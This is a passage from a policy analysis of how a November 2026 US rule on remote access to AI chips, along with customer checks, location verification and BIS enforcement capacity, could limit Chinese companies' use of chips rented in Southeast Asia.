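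Training at home would be difficult, though. Developers would have to rely on Huawei's weaker chips, the few H200s that have entered China and whatever they can smuggle in. They would also need some of that supply to serve their users in China, which would leave fewer chips for training. Finding 20 neoclouds would also be hard if chip sellers keep refusing to sell to any company with a Chinese tenant.

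Some Chinese companies may use data centres in the United States instead. Nanos and colleagues point out that they can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, though a large Chinese-owned cluster in Ohio would attract political attention.

### Governments outside the United States

China's first public comment came from foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning. Asked about Nvidia's limit on 3 November, she said she was not aware of the report and hoped companies from every country would be treated fairly, according to Stan.

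The government reacted more sharply to the rule. On 17 November another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to dealings elsewhere, which fairly describes the rule's effect on a lease between Aolani and ByteDance, neither of which is American.

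The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same day but also asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ministry accused the United States of departing from an understanding between the two presidents, who were due to meet within days. Nine days later, Stan still described countermeasures only as a threat.

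China's interests are mixed. About a year earlier, China had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to help domestic suppliers. Losing rented Nvidia chips hurts Moonshot and ByteDance, but it also gives them a reason to buy from Huawei.

Singapore is reviewing the rule, but the reported halt in shipments is a more immediate problem for all four Southeast Asian countries because it also affects companies there that have never had a Chinese customer. Reports of the halt do not mention Brazil, the fifth country named in the rule.

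### What 17 February will reveal

The reports from November are good evidence that sellers, banks and tenants changed their plans quickly. They do not show how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, because existing leases can continue until 17 February. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events, because within three weeks Nvidia set its limit, Jensen Huang resigned and returned, and BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

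The first deadline is for chips already on their way when the rule took effect. AIAIAI.FYI gives the date as 21 December, presumably because the 30-day period ends on a Saturday. By the February deadline, data centres above the threshold will have to either get a licence or cut their Chinese business.

BIS does not normally publish its decisions on individual licences, so outsiders will have to infer them. Tencent's lease from Oracle may be the clearest case. An American company of Oracle's size is unlikely to ignore the rule, so if Oracle still supplies Tencent from Southeast Asia in March, it probably has a licence. Datasection's disclosures could also provide evidence, because a listed company would probably have to tell investors if it lost its largest customer.

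Smaller neoclouds will be harder to judge. A Chinese tenant that disappears from a customer list may have left, or may have returned under a local company's name. Rental prices could help distinguish the two. If tenants really leave, their chips become available, and rents in the region should fall by much more than 7% unless American customers quickly replace them. If the tenants have only changed their names, the chips will stay busy and rents will barely move.

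## How far customer checks and licences can close the route

A Chinese tenant that returns under a local company's name avoids the November 2026 rule only if the data centre and its suppliers do not check who is behind that company. They have to find out who the customer is, who owns or directs it and, in some cases, what it is computing.

### Who the customer is

A provider can usually identify the customer behind a large lease, and most of the owners in the reported cases seem to have known who was renting their chips. The US government often didn't know, because nobody was required to tell it.

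*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that requiring cloud providers to verify customers and report them to the government would close the gap that let Chinese companies use restricted chips undetected. The argument is right about detection. If the requirement had covered foreign providers, Aolani would have had to report ByteDance in early 2025, about a year before the Wall Street Journal wrote about the two companies' plans. But reporting alone would not have stopped the lease, and before November 2026 BIS would have had no general ground for refusing it.

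Identity checks work less well when the customer is a real company but someone else is the user. According to *Moolenaar*, a House Select Committee on China release about its chairman's concerns, Huawei obtained millions of AI chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company called Sophgo. A contract manufacturer has its customer's design and works with the customer for months. TSMC therefore had more information about Sophgo than most cloud companies have about a tenant, yet the arrangement still lasted long enough to supply Huawei on that scale.

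Resale adds another company that the provider has to rely on for accurate information. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not name resellers among the businesses that must check their customers. In an arrangement like Tencent's in Japan, Datasection would have to ask NowNaw who was using the chips. Datasection could refuse to supply a reseller that would not answer, but it would have trouble verifying an answer because the final customer's contract is with the reseller.

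### Who owns or directs the customer

Company registers show only part of a customer's ownership. A check on the Beijing developer's company in Kuala Lumpur would have reached its offshore parent and probably stopped there. The provider could still have refused the customer because it could not identify the owner. Requiring refusal in such cases may be the most useful ownership rule available, since the provider does not have to find out who the owner is, but it would also turn away honest companies that use offshore parents for tax or privacy.

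American customers need checking too. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found Chinese ownership behind at least two of Nvidia's customers in California. Kenyon's *For Compliance Teams* (2026) reports that Nvidia lists these companies as "preferred" or "elite" partners. On 4 December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that another partner works with four blacklisted Chinese organisations. Nvidia deals with its partners directly and has a large compliance staff, so a small neocloud is unlikely to do better at checking customers it hardly knows.

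The new country licence exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Suppose a Chinese citizen personally owns a cloud company run from California. Because the company has no Chinese parent company, it may well qualify for the exemption, even if its suppliers know who owns it.

Ownership checks can also miss the company that a model is being trained for. A small Singaporean firm with only Singaporean shareholders might rent a cluster, train a model for a Beijing developer and hand over the weights. The rule appears to cover this, because it applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. But the cloud provider would correctly record the customer as Singaporean-owned. It would learn about the developer only if it asked why a small firm needed so many chips and who was paying.

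Payments are often more revealing than share registers. A check on Megaspeed's ownership in 2025 would have led to Tan Yong Pong, while its contract approvals showed billions of dollars in deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary. A company can also route money through an intermediary, but for a lease worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the intermediary must plausibly have that much money.

### What the customer is computing

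How far customer checks and licences can close the route is the hardest question, because ordinary billing shows a provider only how much computing a customer uses. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that the provider can also limit that amount, which is all it needs to do to stay under BIS's threshold.

Other parts of the system, such as the exemption for recommender systems, do depend on what the customer is computing. BIS may also approve leases on conditions, for example that the customer serves a finished model and does not train a new one. A provider could probably catch a customer that trained continuously on a whole cluster, but it would have more trouble catching one that trained for a few hours a night or made small improvements to a model it was also serving.

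CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined a narrower control that would bar American cloud companies from supporting military, security or intelligence work in China. This would not affect ordinary business, and a provider could apply it to institutions that the government had named. But a weapons laboratory's civilian contractor would look like any other software company, and the provider cannot read the contractor's data to tell the difference.

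On a managed platform, the provider runs the training software and the customer brings only its data and program, so the provider can see more of what the customer is doing. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would omit these platforms, even though their use is easier to check than that of the service it would cover. IAPS wants to extend the bill to managed platforms.

### What banks have learned

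Egan and Heim took the idea of customer checks from banking, and the National Law Review notes that the 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner much as US anti-money-laundering rules do.

Banks depend partly on the firms that set up companies for clients, and those firms do not always ask who the client is. In 2012 the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman published an experiment in which they emailed about 3,700 such firms around the world, posing as customers. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. The experiment did not test the banks that later open accounts for shell companies. But a cloud provider that checks a shell company faces the same difficulty as a bank, and it has less experience and usually no legal power to demand more documents.

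Customer checks at banks have also failed despite plenty of warning. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers at Danske Bank's Estonian branch. Much of the money was suspicious, and much of it belonged to shell companies. The branch earned unusually high profits from these customers. A neocloud that gets most of its revenue from one Chinese tenant has a similar reason not to check that tenant too closely.

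The cost of ownership checks is easier to measure than the crime they prevent, because nobody knows how much money criminals would launder without them. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at what 11 banks had spent on complying with anti-money-laundering law. Compliance made up about 2% of operating costs at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, checking customers' identities accounted for 29% of compliance spending.

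Those proportions suggest that the cost would burden neoclouds more than Oracle. The size of the rental matters even more. Renting one H100 for five hours costs around $14, so a check at BIS's 2024 estimate of $39 would cost nearly three times as much as the rental. For a lease like Tencent's, spending a million dollars on investigators would add less than 0.02% to the price.

ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* draws a broader parallel with finance. The United States can track money around the world because so much trade uses the dollar, and it and a few allies hold a similar position in the advanced chip industry. The parallel works well for chip sales but less well for chip use. A foreign company that pays in dollars usually needs an American bank for each payment, which gives US authorities repeated chances to notice something wrong. A Malaysian company may need an American supplier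 only once, when it buys an Nvidia chip, and can then rent the chip to a hundred customers without any of those contracts passing through an American company.

### Checking where a chip is

Several members of Congress want to require location verification for AI chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version would give companies 180 days to equip chips for export with a way to verify their location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Licence holders would have to tell the Commerce Department if someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or moved it from the place named in the licence.

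One method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh question, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within three milliseconds, it can be at most 300 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection can also cause one. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, calls the method one of the most promising and notes a demonstration on H100s.

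Regular location checks would have helped a great deal with Megaspeed, because they could have shown which of the chips that Nvidia's inspectors could not find were still in Southeast Asia. They would not have helped with INF Tech's lease, since those chips were supposed to be in Jakarta and would have passed every check while engineers in Shanghai used them.

A chip has even less information about its user than the data centre does. The instructions it receives from the operator's software can look the same whether the person who wrote them is in Jakarta or Shanghai. *Chip Security* (Huizenga, 2026), an amendment proposed in June, would have the government study ways to verify whether someone had illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip. This wording could cover checks on use, but a chip could identify illegal access only if it could link its work to a verified customer. That would require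 the cloud company's cooperation and raise the same privacy objections as other monitoring.

Location checks could still support the remote-access rule indirectly. They would let BIS count the chips at each site without relying on the operator. If a data centre had 5,000 chips but listed customers for only 3,000, BIS would know to ask about the other 2,000. Location checks would also make smuggling harder, which would make renting more attractive to Chinese companies and the licences for rented chips more important.

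In July 2026, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). It is unclear whether the final bill will include it.

### Who would do the checking

BIS has few people for this work. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. In Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, he asked for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad, and for the unit's budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million. The unit enforces all of BIS's controls, including those on Russia, aircraft parts and chip-making machines.

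The number of export control officers abroad has roughly doubled in a year, from 12 in June 2025 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). But they are still spread thin. According to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), one officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none. BIS (2025) told Congress that its agents handled an average of 26 cases each, with another 19 leads waiting.

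More money for BIS may not go to controlling rented chips. GAO, the federal audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. BIS used most of its recent increases to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for the security of information and communications technology, the kind of work that produced its 2024 customer-check proposal. Kessler said the new office was now concentrating on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, and he asked for no extra money for it, so BIS is less likely to finish the proposal soon.

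Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* puts the whole request at $450 million, up from $235 million. Even if Congress grants all of it, BIS will need time to hire and train people, and data centres with large Chinese tenants need licences by 17 February 2027. Licensing staff will also have to handle applications from ordinary buyers in the five newly restricted countries. Kessler asked for 38 more engineers and technical experts four months before the new rule added to the workload.

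BIS can make up for some of this with heavy penalties. It imposed $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In Kessler's examples, the illegal act was delivering chip-making equipment, design software or smuggled servers. A case about a rented cluster would be harder to prove, because BIS would have to show what the provider knew about its customer and perhaps defend its view that renting to a new tenant can count as a transfer.

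A licence requirement also blocks only the deals that BIS is willing to refuse. Kenyon reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though far fewer have arrived by Grunewald's count. But an administration that approves so many chips for China itself might also approve large leases in Malaysia. The new rule would then mainly give it a record of those leases.

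### What host governments can do

BIS officials need the operator's consent or the Malaysian government's help to search a data centre in Johor. The government can enter the building, demand the operator's customer records and compare its customs declarations with the machines inside. It also approves power connections and land for data centres, so it knows about every large site before the chips arrive.

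The Megaspeed case shows that an investigation can go badly when authorities do not share information. Singapore's police lacked records from abroad, and US authorities could not inspect servers that had left Singapore.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required notice before anyone exports or transships American AI chips. That helps against smuggling, because the government can stop a shipment at the port. It has no similar chance to stop a Chinese customer from logging in remotely, and it has little reason of its own to do so, because the customer pays a Malaysian company, uses Malaysian electricity and breaks no Malaysian law.

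BIS's threats against countries that tolerate evasion may get some cooperation from governments that want more data centres. But a government may do only the minimum if its companies need licences that their American competitors do not. BIS could give both operators and their governments a reason to help by offering faster licences to operators in countries that inspect data centres and share tenant records.

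### Large clusters and small rentals

The checks work best on the largest leases, because there are few enough for BIS to examine closely even with its present staff. Five arrangements, involving INF Tech, Tencent's two providers, ByteDance and Megaspeed, account for between a third and a half of the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese companies rent abroad, if ByteDance's plan is counted in full.

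Large clusters are also hard to hide. At 1,400 watts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, 20,000 H100s need 28 megawatts. The operator has to arrange that power well in advance, and lenders, builders and server makers know about the project. A cluster at the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s needs only about one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary data centre. The threshold is therefore well below the size that outsiders are likely to notice, and for clusters between those two sizes BIS has to rely on what sellers and operators find out.

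A customer can stay below the threshold by spreading its work over unconnected providers, none of which sees the total. Banks partly address this kind of splitting by sending reports of suspicious transactions to a government office that can combine them. The November rule does not create a similar pool of reports for small rentals.

But to replace one million H100-equivalents with rentals just below the threshold, Chinese companies would need to spread them across more than 1,300 unconnected sites. A start-up could meet much of its demand this way, but ByteDance or Alibaba could not.

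Checking every small rental would cost a lot and probably find little. A provider might reasonably ask a customer who wants 300 chips to disclose its owners and source of funds, and ask much less of a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. Some Chinese engineers would get access through small rentals, but one chip for an afternoon is far too little computing power to train a model like Kimi K3.

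Chip licences are even less useful for controlling access to hosted models, because a developer in Beijing can collect an American model's answers for distillation without renting any chips. The model's provider can look for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but those accounts may belong to resellers or to people outside China. Any control would have to apply to the model and its accounts, so the scope of the Remote Access Security Act matters even to AI companies that don't rent out hardware.

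### Chips and fissile material

People who call chips a chokepoint for AI sometimes compare them with enriched uranium and plutonium. Chips and these nuclear materials are hard to make, and only a few suppliers can make them well. They are also physical goods that an inspector can count or weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount a country could use to make a bomb.

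The comparison fails because people can use chips without possessing them. A country cannot build a bomb with uranium held elsewhere, so accounting for all the uranium goes a long way towards controlling its use. But inspectors could account for every H100 in Malaysia and still not know that a company in Beijing had trained a model on them. Most countries have also agreed by treaty to admit nuclear inspectors, while no such treaty covers AI chips, which have far more ordinary users than highly enriched uranium does.

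One advantage of renting chips over selling them is that the owner keeps the chips and can refuse further service. Russia has a similar arrangement with Iran's Bushehr reactor. It supplies the fuel and takes it back once spent, so Iran gets electricity without keeping the plutonium in the fuel. A customer who rents chips, however, keeps the trained model, so the owner has the most power before a training run begins, which is also when a licence is most useful.

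Chips are a controllable chokepoint for large-scale computing, though a less secure one than fissile material. The United States can control a big cluster abroad if it learns about the tenant in time and the owner would rather lose that tenant than its supply of new chips. Most owners would give up the tenant today because nobody else sells enough chips as good as Nvidia's. If Huawei could one day fill a Malaysian operator's orders, the operator could keep its Chinese tenants and build its next cluster without BIS's permission.
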